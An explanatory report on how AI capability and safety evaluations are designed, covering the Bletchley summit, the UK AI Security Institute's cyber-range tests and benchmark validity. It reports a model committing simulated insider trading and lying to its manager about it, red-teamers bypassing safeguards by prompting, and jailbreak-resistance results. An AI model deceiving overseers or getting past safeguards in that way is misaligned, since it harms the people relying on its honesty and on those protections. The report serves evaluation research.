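# How capability and safety evaluations of AI models should be designed, and who decides which metrics count

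## What an AI evaluation is, and what the 2023 summit asked of it

An AI evaluation is a planned procedure for gathering evidence about what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can prevent it from doing. Developers evaluate models while building them and again before release. Governments and independent organisations also run evaluations, mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom and with which protections. Governments use them to judge how a new model could affect public safety.

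The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines evaluations as "systematic assessments of an AI system's safety-relevant properties" and notes that they set no conditions for deployment. Most of these tests do not end in a pass or a fail. According to the same paper, most evaluations of the most advanced systems in 2023 took place inside the leading AI companies, and nobody outside could verify the results. Governments first jointly claimed a share in that work at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

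### One test from start to finish

A recent example comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models. A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. The institute gave it stronger security controls than an earlier range and did not deliberately add any weaknesses.

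The institute asked three OpenAI models to compromise this network without human help. It disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from assisting in cyberattacks, and ran the test without internet access or human defenders. According to Mathur's Hindustan Times report, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion (an infrastructure fault cut one short), and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

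From that score, the institute concluded that both Astra models can compromise a simulated, hardened company network on their own, with no known attack path to follow. It did not conclude that any OpenAI customer could do the same to a real company, because a real attacker would face the models' safeguards, would first have to get into the network, and might face a security team trying to stop the attack. A misconfiguration also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers had intended, so the runs are weak evidence of whether the models can break in from outside. The institute plans a new version of the test with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

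It nonetheless described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of what the models can do once inside a network, because a test that a model passes every time cannot show how much harder a task it could manage. The claim is less secure for a whole attack, from first entry to final goal, because the models had a head start.

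The construct is the property a test is meant to measure, which in this example is the ability to take over a well-protected network unaided. The metric is the number or grade that expresses the result, here the share of completed runs that succeeded. The two Astra models are equal on that metric but differ on another, the cost of the median successful run, which was $168 with the newer model and $429 with its predecessor.

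A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. Before the Bletchley summit, UK government researchers compared how language models from 2021 to 2023 did on the same 101 microbiology questions. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% in two years. The researchers wanted to learn about misuse, which is harder to measure than accuracy, because a model that answers questions about microbes well may or may not help someone grow a dangerous one. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it claims to measure.

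### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Zero Energy and the microbiology questions are both capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when evaluators draw out its best performance. The institute switched the safeguards off because a refusal would have hidden the ability it wanted to measure.

Capability tests come in several forms, and the institute's early plans combined them. Automated question sets are cheap to run and cover many topics, but shallowly, so they mainly serve to show which areas need closer testing. Domain experts then probe what the model knows and try to bypass its protections, which is called red-teaming. In an uplift study, researchers assess how much a model would help a person with a harmful task compared with existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations, such as Zero Energy, give the model tools and a goal and leave it to carry out many steps.

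A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For the summit, the research organisation Apollo Research built a simulated company in which a language model managed a stock portfolio. The researchers told the model that insider trading is illegal, then sent it messages suggesting that the company was close to bankruptcy, followed by a tip from a simulated colleague about an unannounced merger. The model bought the stock 70% of the time, and frequently denied having inside information when its simulated manager asked. The finding concerned the model's choice, since its ability to place the trade was not in doubt. The AI Safety Institute presented this as a demonstration built on one scenario, from which no one could infer how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

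Safeguard evaluations test whether protections such as refusals and filters withstand attempts to bypass them. The institute's researchers worked with the company Faculty AI to try to bypass the safeguards of the language models of 2023. Basic prompting worked immediately in a task with both harmless and harmful uses, more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and in some cases the safeguards never triggered. How to conduct such tests is still disputed. In November 2026, Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

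None of these kinds of test can replace another. A model with a dangerous capability but strong safeguards may pose less risk to the public than a weaker model whose safeguards anyone can bypass. The Zero Energy result doesn't show how the public version of GPT-6 Astra would respond to the same request.

### What the roundtables asked for

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society came to Bletchley Park. On the first day they split into eight closed roundtables, and that evening the UK published short summaries agreed with the chairs. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) states that it published the summaries as chair of the summit and not as a UK government policy document, so they record the discussions but are not binding.

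Three of the eight roundtables dealt directly with how to test. Roundtable 4, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, discussed the risks of integrating frontier AI into society. Its participants wanted better and more comprehensive technical evaluations that include societal metrics and account for the setting in which people use a model. They wanted testing to be continuous and to cover whole workflows, "not just static datasets". They also asked governments to give a wide cross-section of citizens, including young people, a voice in how society uses AI, for example on advisory boards. The summary does not mention giving citizens a say in the metrics.

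Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, chaired Roundtable 5, on what developers should do as they scale up their models. Participants accepted that companies were making progress with their own safety policies but regarded these as a baseline that could not replace government standards and regulation. They called for standardised benchmarks from "trusted external third parties" and gave as examples the UK and US AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies that had only just been announced.

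Roundtable 8 brought scientists together under Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser. According to the published summary, the burden of proving safety should stay with AI vendors, while the scientific community designs the tests that demonstrate safety to policymakers. Participants worried that very few people design and evaluate AI, and they wanted social science used alongside technical methods. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that McLean told the press that day that the burden of proof should rest with suppliers "and those in the scientific community". This differs from the summary in an important way, because scientists would have to help prove that AI is safe as well as design the tests.

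Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, compared the safety policies that companies brought to these sessions to schoolchildren marking their own homework. She also pointed out that the companies contradicted themselves. They wanted more time to test their products before regulation arrived, but they also wanted to release them because, they said, only ordinary users can test them properly.

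### The safety-testing statement

On the second day, a smaller group agreed a text on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. Ten companies joined them: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The day before, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's general statement on AI risk, but Rappler reported that it was absent from this session and did not endorse the testing text.

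The participants agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for "critical national security, safety and societal risks". They wanted tests before and after deployment, and divided the work roughly as follows.

| Party | Responsibility under the statement |
|---|---|
| Developers | Devise and conduct safety tests; reduce risks and fix vulnerabilities |
| Governments where models are developed | Set the overall framework, including standards; see that external evaluations take place; share results with countries where the model will be deployed, where they can do so safely |
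| Governments where models are deployed | Keep their existing responsibility to protect their own citizens |
| Deployers and users | Use the systems safely |

Developers therefore continued to design their own tests, and governments added a second layer of testing. The statement does not require companies to hand over models, and it does not specify what should happen when a model does badly. Shared standards were to follow "in due course". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the result in stronger terms, as an agreement to "state-led testing" before release, and adds that the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), Kak, one of the few civil society representatives in the session, said the consensus would remain fragile until lawmakers wrote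 it into national regulation, and asked what consequences would follow when an evaluation found harm.

### A state body for testing

The UK's own contribution was the AI Safety Institute. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced it on 26 October, and the government published its functions and scope on 2 November, as Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team set up earlier that year with an initial £100 million. Its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, through evaluations, basic research and the exchange of information between companies, governments and the public. (It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.)

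The UK government gave two main reasons for having such a body: developers' own safety research followed no common standard of quality or consistency, and some national security tests require secret knowledge that only governments hold. It also said the institute would not be a regulator, would take no responsibility for release decisions, and would never designate a system as safe. Participants in Roundtable 8, however, had asked scientists for tests that demonstrate safety. The institute's tests might warn of a danger, but a clean result would not prove that none existed.

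### The dispute over scope

According to Computer Weekly, more than 100 civil society organisations had already called the summit "a missed opportunity" in an open letter, arguing that large technology companies dominated it and that workers and others likely to be affected by AI had no place there. Some attendees raised similar objections. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), twelve signatories pointed to a decade of evidence of harm from existing systems, including discrimination and privacy lapses. They wanted laws requiring independent testing at every stage, and evaluations of AI systems in the settings where people use them. Schaake, who had chaired Roundtable 4, signed the communique.

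In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that the organisers had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and so ignored years of research on the problems of systems already in use. In PoliticsHome's *AI Summit’s Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, two Amnesty International staff members complained that the plans for testing focused on technical evaluation and left out established measures of human rights.

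The case for concentrating on frontier models is that their future capabilities are hard to predict. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce and then the institute, told the summit that the computing power behind AI had grown by a factor of 10 million in ten years, and that nobody in the room knew how the next jumps would translate into capabilities or harms. A decade of research on biased algorithms is of limited help in predicting this. Participants in Roundtable 2 gave another reason to test early, which is that nobody can withdraw an open model with a dangerous capability once a developer has released it. Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management at Oxford who did not count himself among those who fear extinction from AI, defended the focus on practical grounds, because he thought the alternative to this summit was no summit.

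The charge of narrowness applies more to the summit's agenda and guest list than to the plans for testing. The statement of 2 November names societal risks, and the institute's earliest work included a study of bias. Its researchers asked a language model to recommend careers to fictional teenagers. The model suggested diplomat 93% of the time for a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested historian instead.

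Only the critics' point about setting still holds. *Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that had signed the communique, argues more fully that safety depends on the setting in which a model is used, so tests on a model such as GPT-4 reveal little about the safety of a product built on it. This applies whether the model is used in a benefits office or in a cyberattack. The people who feared frontier risks therefore needed tests in realistic settings as much as their critics did. The choice between present and future harms was never the hardest part of the problem, and several participants rejected that choice at the time.

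### The questions left open

Participants at Bletchley widely agreed that somebody should test frontier models, but they agreed on very little about how. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, left asking for "clear standards and best practices". Three months later the AI Safety Institute still found "virtually no established standards of best practice". Participants had proposed more demanding ideas but deferred them to later summits. These included presuming a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, testing during training (long before release), and limiting how often a system may fail, measured in a way that others can reproduce. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, doubted that testing could ever be exhaustive and wanted developers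 to act quickly when problems appear.

The summit also left unclear who should choose the tests. Different participants at Bletchley assigned the work to scientists, trusted outside bodies or the developers themselves, with governments responsible for standards and citizens given a minor role. The new institute chose its own evaluations and kept the details confidential so that developers could not game them. This is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents the public from checking the choice. What the institute can evaluate also depends on the access others give it. In October 2026 it was still receiving models under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. This was weeks after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed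 them.

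## Turning a feared harm into something that can be measured

The testing statement from Bletchley Park named only kinds of risk that are too broad to measure. Before choosing a test, someone has to decide which harm they mean, how a model could contribute to it, and what they would accept as evidence. If they get this wrong, even a well-run test will fail to measure the harm they are worried about.

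### From a harm to a number

Suppose a health ministry worries that AI models will help criminals attack hospitals. This could happen in several ways. An experienced gang might use a model to work faster, beginners might attempt an attack that was previously beyond them, or an AI agent might carry out the whole attack unaided. A threat model describes one such path, including the actor, the steps and the outcome. For example, a small group with basic technical skills buys a stolen password, uses an AI model to take control of a hospital's network, and encrypts patient records for ransom, which forces staff to postpone operations.

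Writing this down rules out some tests. The group buys access, so the evaluators don't need to test whether the model can break in from outside. The group could also carry out part of the attack without a model, so the evaluators need an uplift study.

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) offer a useful scheme for the remaining steps. They argue that evaluating generative AI resembles measuring democracy or ideology, which social scientists cannot observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Their scheme adapts a framework from Adcock and Collier (2001) and has four levels. The background concept is everything that people associate with a term. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that ties the term to things people can observe, and it includes indicators, which are the variables to record. The measurement instruments are the practical procedures, such as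 scoring rules and instructions for annotators, and the measurements are the results.

Wallach and colleagues work through the example of text that demeans social groups. The right-hand column applies the same levels to the hospital illustration.

| Level | Demeaning text | Help with an attack on a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Every meaning of text that demeans any social group | Every way a model could help someone attack a computer system |
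| Systematised concept | Text that fits listed patterns, such as comparing one of the chosen groups to animals or a disease | The added ability of people with basic skills to take over a hospital network, starting from a stolen password |
| Indicators (part of the definition) | How often each pattern occurs in an output | Whether a participant gains full control within a set time, and how many stages they complete |
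| Instruments | Guidelines, trained annotators and a rule for adding up the counts | A simulated hospital network, one group with the model and one without, and logs of each stage |
| Measurement | The total count for a set of outputs | The difference in success rate between the two groups |

The systematised concept is the construct, and the metric is how evaluators express the bottom row. According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from a loose idea to a dataset without defining the concept. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, came with only general definitions of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one. Small choices also matter, such as whether a test for word-for-word repetition of training data should count a match of 30 tokens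 (words or parts of words) or require 50.

An explicit definition also lets people who cannot read scoring code object to it. Hospital IT staff, for example, could point out that losing the backups would do more damage than losing the live records.

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity to check in a measurement. A measurement has face validity if its definition and test look reasonable, and content validity if they cover the important parts of the concept. Its results should agree with those from a trusted test of the same concept (convergent validity) and differ from those for other concepts (discriminant validity). They should also fit what researchers already know about the concept (hypothesis validity) and help predict related events outside the test (predictive validity). Consequential validity concerns the effects of measuring, such as when a public collection of attack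 tasks could give attackers practice material.

Some of these checks are hard to carry out. A new test can be compared with a trusted one only if a trusted one exists, and Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few AI benchmarks, if any, have gone through this kind of validation.

### Two starting points from 2023

Two papers published in the months before the summit took different starting points for studying how a model leads to harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) starts with the worst that a model could do. It proposes that developers test for dangerous capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills or strong manipulation, and test separately whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities for harm. The results would feed into risk assessments, which would then inform decisions about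 training, deployment and security.

AI companies were already testing for some feared harms by July 2023, when Google DeepMind held a roundtable with CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The report on the event lists tests for autonomous replication, knowledge useful for making weapons, cyber operations, manipulation and deception, long-term planning, and a model's understanding of its own development and testing. It describes these tests as "a productive first step" but not a comprehensive approach.

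*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposed three layers of evaluation: the system's capability, its interaction with people, and its impact on the wider systems around it. For misinformation, an evaluator would test whether the model produces false statements, then study what happens when people use it, and then look for wider effects such as a change in public trust in the media. A later paper on human annotation, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), describes the capability layer as an early indicator of harm but not sufficient evidence of it.

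Both approaches include capability tests, but they differ mainly in what must follow. In the hospital case, Shevlane and colleagues would next test whether the model tends to misuse its skills. Weidinger and colleagues would study whether criminals get further with the model than without it, and whether hospitals suffer more attacks once it is widely available. The first approach suits irreversible harms because developers can get the results before release, whereas evidence of systemic impact arrives after the damage has begun. It is poorly suited to gradual harms such as a loss of trust in the media, which could come from millions of unremarkable uses, none of which would show up as a dangerous capability.

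### Six metrics and what each leaves out

Evaluators can now choose among at least six kinds of metric. Two come from the agenda of Shevlane and colleagues, and two others, human uplift and societal impact, correspond to the outer layers that Weidinger and colleagues proposed.

| Metric | Question it answers | Example for the hospital case | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Can the model do the harmful task when evaluators draw out its best performance? | Share of runs in which the model takes over a simulated network | Whether the released product would help, or whether anyone would ask it to |
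| Propensity | Does the model choose harmful behaviour when it has an alternative? | Share of runs in which an agent attacks a system outside its assignment | Whether the attack would succeed, or how often the situation arises |
| Safeguard robustness | How much effort does it take to get past refusals and filters? | Hours of expert work before the model assists | How much damage the assistance would then do |
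| Human uplift | How much further do people get with the model than without it? | Difference in success rate between two groups | What people with other skills, or with the next model, could do |
| Severity-weighted risk | How much harm should we expect, given how often failures happen and how serious they are? | Expected yearly cost of attacks that a model assisted | Harms whose frequency nobody can estimate |
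| Societal impact | What changes once many people use such models? | Change in the number and cost of attacks on hospitals | Which model caused the change, or anything at all before release |

Which row matters depends on the decision. A developer deciding how well to protect an unreleased model from theft needs the capability figure, because thieves can remove the model's safeguards. A developer deciding whether to offer the model to the public also needs to know how well the safeguards hold. A health ministry planning its defences cares most about uplift and trends in actual attacks. Developers and researchers nonetheless often report a single number as a measure of safety.

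### What existing safety benchmarks count

In practice, researchers have concentrated on a small part of this range. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for risks their designers defined in advance, using triggers also chosen in advance. Another 33 search for new versions of familiar risks, for instance by automatically varying the prompts. Five include well-documented weaknesses of machine learning that safety tests usually ignore, and only two look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated.

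The scoring is similarly uniform. In 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%), the main or only metric is a pass/fail proportion, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. In 143 benchmarks, each test is a single exchange with the model. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicating trends.

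Testing for known risks is reasonable, since every threat model describes a risk that somebody has already thought of. But a good score is misleading when readers take it as evidence about risks the test didn't cover, and only 72 of the benchmarks state explicitly which risks they address. Pass/fail scoring has the more basic flaw of ignoring severity, so explaining how to pick a lock and explaining how to disable a hospital's backups each count as one failure.

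### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for one part of this problem. Benchmarks give each category of harm whatever weight its designers chose, while real users ask about some subjects far more often than others. The correction multiplies the failure rate by the share of real requests that fall into the category:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

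They applied it to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots.

| Category | Refusal rate | Failure rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.049 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 |
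| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.152 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.194 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 |

The model's failure rate was only slightly higher for sexual content than for violence, but the estimated exposure is almost ten times as high, at about 115 in every 10,000 requests compared with 12. (The main table in the paper has the refusal rates and results of these two categories the wrong way round. With its figures for violence, 0.194 × 0.0079 gives 0.0015 and not the printed 0.0115. The appendix has the pairing shown here.)

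The result comes from an old model and should not be used as an estimate for a current one. The method also assumes that benchmark prompts resemble what people ask, and that every answer other than a refusal does harm. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample, and present the exercise as showing that even rough prevalence figures can change how a harm is assessed.

The formula could be badly misleading for the hospital attack. Very few users ask for help with such attacks, so the calibrated frequency would be close to zero, yet a single success could do more damage than thousands of offensive jokes. An evaluator therefore has to include severity too. Prevalence can also change quickly, because criminals who hear that a model helps with attacks will start asking it for help.

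As an illustration, Yu and colleagues estimated the yearly copyright liability of a platform with about 1,000 daily users. They multiplied five quantities: a 0.6% failure rate for GPT-4 Turbo when users tried to trick it into copyright violations, a 1% share of queries containing such tricks, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to legal action, 3.6 million queries a year, and a typical award of $31,591. The product is about $14,000, which they rounded to $10,000 because they worked only in powers of ten. Some of the inputs are very rough. They had no figure for the share of trick queries that concern copyright, so they counted all of them. The typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is lower than the ordinary average when a few awards are enormous. The exercise is useful because anyone can see each guess and replace it.

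In a second example, with 2026 models, the answer depends heavily on factors outside the model. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell short of a good response 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the calculation weights the results by each chatbot's share of use, 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. The weighted figure would help a public health agency decide which company to approach first, while the unweighted one would be more useful to parents choosing a chatbot for their child.

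### When a safety score tracks general capability

A benchmark can also measure something other than the property in its title. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Safetywashing* that many safety scores rise just because models become more capable. If so, a developer could present a gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

They began with 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled the columns to have the same average and spread. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of the columns along which the models differ most, and used each model's position on it as its capability score. For the 26 chat models, this component accounted for 70.8% of the variation in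 the grid.

In the last step, Ren and colleagues compared the ranking of models by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. They expressed the match as a Spearman correlation, which is 100% when the two orders are identical and −100% when one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

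Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. Knowing what is right is a separate construct from doing it, and only the knowledge improved reliably with capability. More capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy, which means repeating a user's preferred answer (a correlation of −66.8%). They were also somewhat worse at resisting three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to defeat safeguards (−28.4% to −42.8%).

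The choice of metric alone can create this problem. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. On the same questions, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so an accurate model can score well even if it is poorly calibrated.

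A close correlation with capability is not always a defect in a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues also included a test of knowledge relevant to cyberattacks, scored so that more knowledge means less safety, and found a correlation of −86.0%. This is expected, because the test measures a dangerous capability. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good, either. Ren and colleagues accept that a real safety property can improve with capability, but in that case they would rather researchers work on problems that more capable models will not solve by themselves.

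### What later studies found

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, but newer work supports its main warning and identifies a further problem. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks, after dropping those that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in a similar order. Benchmarks of the same capability usually did, but those for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often did not, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are poor, since a concept such as bias may have several largely unrelated parts.

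The case against one popular metric, accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ, is stronger. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

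Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another language model, predicted better than the concept being measured which benchmarks would agree. Format may also have affected the results of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which looked for common factors behind eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the differences between models, and three explained 77%: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. But the two benchmarks behind the third factor are also the only two in the set that score answers by simple text matching, so the scoring may account for part of what they have in common.

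In the same study, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer could therefore raise a refusal score by making its model less useful, and buyers who saw only that score would not notice.

There is more encouraging evidence that propensity can be measured separately from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' tendency to choose harmful actions with their place in a popular ranking of general quality. The correlation between quality and safety was only about 0.10, so more capable models were hardly any safer by this measure.

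An AI agent can also appear safe because it is incompetent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from several agent safety benchmarks run on models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and records how much of each task they complete. The safety score the paper derives from it doesn't account for refusals, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of 18 models, 0.89, but was one of the weakest on a test of graduate-level science. On another benchmark, it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless. Weakness doesn't explain every result, since the model with the lowest science score had a poor safety score on AgentHarm. The study is small and exploratory, but it gives a practical reason to record refusals and failed attempts separately.

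### One label, several quantities

Evaluators may use the same words for different measurements. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and the definitions of their metrics. The safety score in NESSiE depends on whether a model keeps information from people who should not have it. CASTLE's safety score gives equal weight to several aspects of safety for individual users, and MedSafetyBench's is a weighted measure of medical safety. A score on one of these benchmarks therefore cannot be converted into a score on another.

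Other labels have the same problem. Some benchmarks define attack success rate as the share of all jailbreak attempts that work, while others count each successful strategy once or grade the severity of the result. A high refusal rate is good when the test requests are harmful but bad when they are harmless. Solanke has not counted such clashes across the catalogue, so the examples don't establish how common they are. He recommends that every benchmark come with a standard entry stating exactly what its metrics mean, who or what judges the answers, and how the results are combined.

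A better definition can also stop a model from passing with a trivial strategy, such as refusing everything. NESSiE's second metric gives credit only if the model withholds the information in one case and supplies it in a matching case where the user is entitled to it.

R-Judge, which tests whether models can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones, has no such protection in its headline metric, the F1 score. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Since 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculated that this earns an F1 of 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested, all of which distinguished safe from unsafe records to some degree. Balanced accuracy,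 which averages the success rates on the two kinds of record, gives the same program 0.5, the score expected from random guessing.

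## Building tests that measure what they claim to

Once evaluators know what they want to measure, they have to choose a kind of test, write the tasks and decide how hard to try to draw out the model's best performance. A mistake in any of these can invalidate the result. Some of the most widely quoted AI scores of 2026 came from benchmarks in which a large share of the tasks didn't work.

### Five kinds of test

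Someone who wants to know whether a model would help criminals attack a hospital could start with questions about cyberattacks. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but open questions show more about what the model understands. To mark open answers quickly, experts write a rubric listing what a good answer must contain, and a second language model applies it. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, such tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report.

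Question sets tend to overstate how much a model would help a beginner. Experts write the questions in precise technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The institute advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

In expert red teaming, a specialist may work through the steps of a specific crime to see where the model helps, or start from a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. A full exercise can take several weeks, so it usually covers few subjects and tries each scenario once. One attempt isn't enough to distinguish a reliable ability from a lucky answer, and a specialist may get help from the model that a beginner could not.

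Many of the institute's agent tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. A program can check whether the model found the text, so evaluators can repeat the task many times, although each run takes computing time. A model that passes may have only one of the skills a real attack requires. It may also pass in a way the designers didn't foresee. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the record of past changes to the code.

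A simulated environment combines many tasks into one, such as taking over a whole company network. Building one takes far more work than building a single task, and in May 2026 the institute had only two for cybersecurity, known as cyber ranges. The results are misleading if the designers leave out something important, such as security staff who would notice the attack.

The last of the five designs is an uplift study, which randomly assigns people to work with or without the model. It is the only one that directly measures how much difference the model makes to the person using it. It is also the slowest and usually the most expensive. Participants in the biology trial described below spent a total of more than 20,000 hours in the laboratory. If very few people in either group succeed, even a trial of that size can be inconclusive.

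No evaluator can afford a human trial for every model and every harm. The institute plans to start with automated tests and move to expert probing, and perhaps a human trial, only if the early results are worrying or surprising. The risk is that a dangerous model scores poorly on the automated tests and nobody looks further. The institute considers it an open question how reliably these tests can substitute for expert probing and human trials.

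Outside testers also have little time, because they often get a model just before its release. The institute therefore writes down its methods, and even drafts the report, before it receives the model. This also makes it harder to adjust the test after seeing the results.

### How carefully researchers build benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to find out how much attention their designers pay to construct validity. The team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut them to 522. A group of 29 experts read those papers and kept 445, then answered 21 questions about each benchmark.

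| Part of the benchmark | Finding |
|---|---|
| Definition | 78.2% define what they measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested |
| Tasks | Fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks; 40.7% use at least some artificial ones |
| Choice of items | 12.3% rely entirely on data that was easy to obtain, and another 27.0% do so in part |
| Scoring | 81.3% require an exact match with a stored answer for at least some items |
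| Comparison of models | 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Validity | 53.4% offer evidence that the benchmark measures its construct |

The last figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design came closer to what users want. Nearly half of the papers didn't contain even that suggestion.

Using convenient data can distort a result in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses these problems cannot measure how well a model handles larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues say are difficult for language models.

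Bean and colleagues also apply their advice to GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics word problems. Its designers describe it as useful for probing reasoning, but the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model may get one wrong because it multiplied incorrectly. The designers gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues suggest letting every model answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program evaluates, which would remove arithmetic from the score. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, and object mainly when people treat it as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

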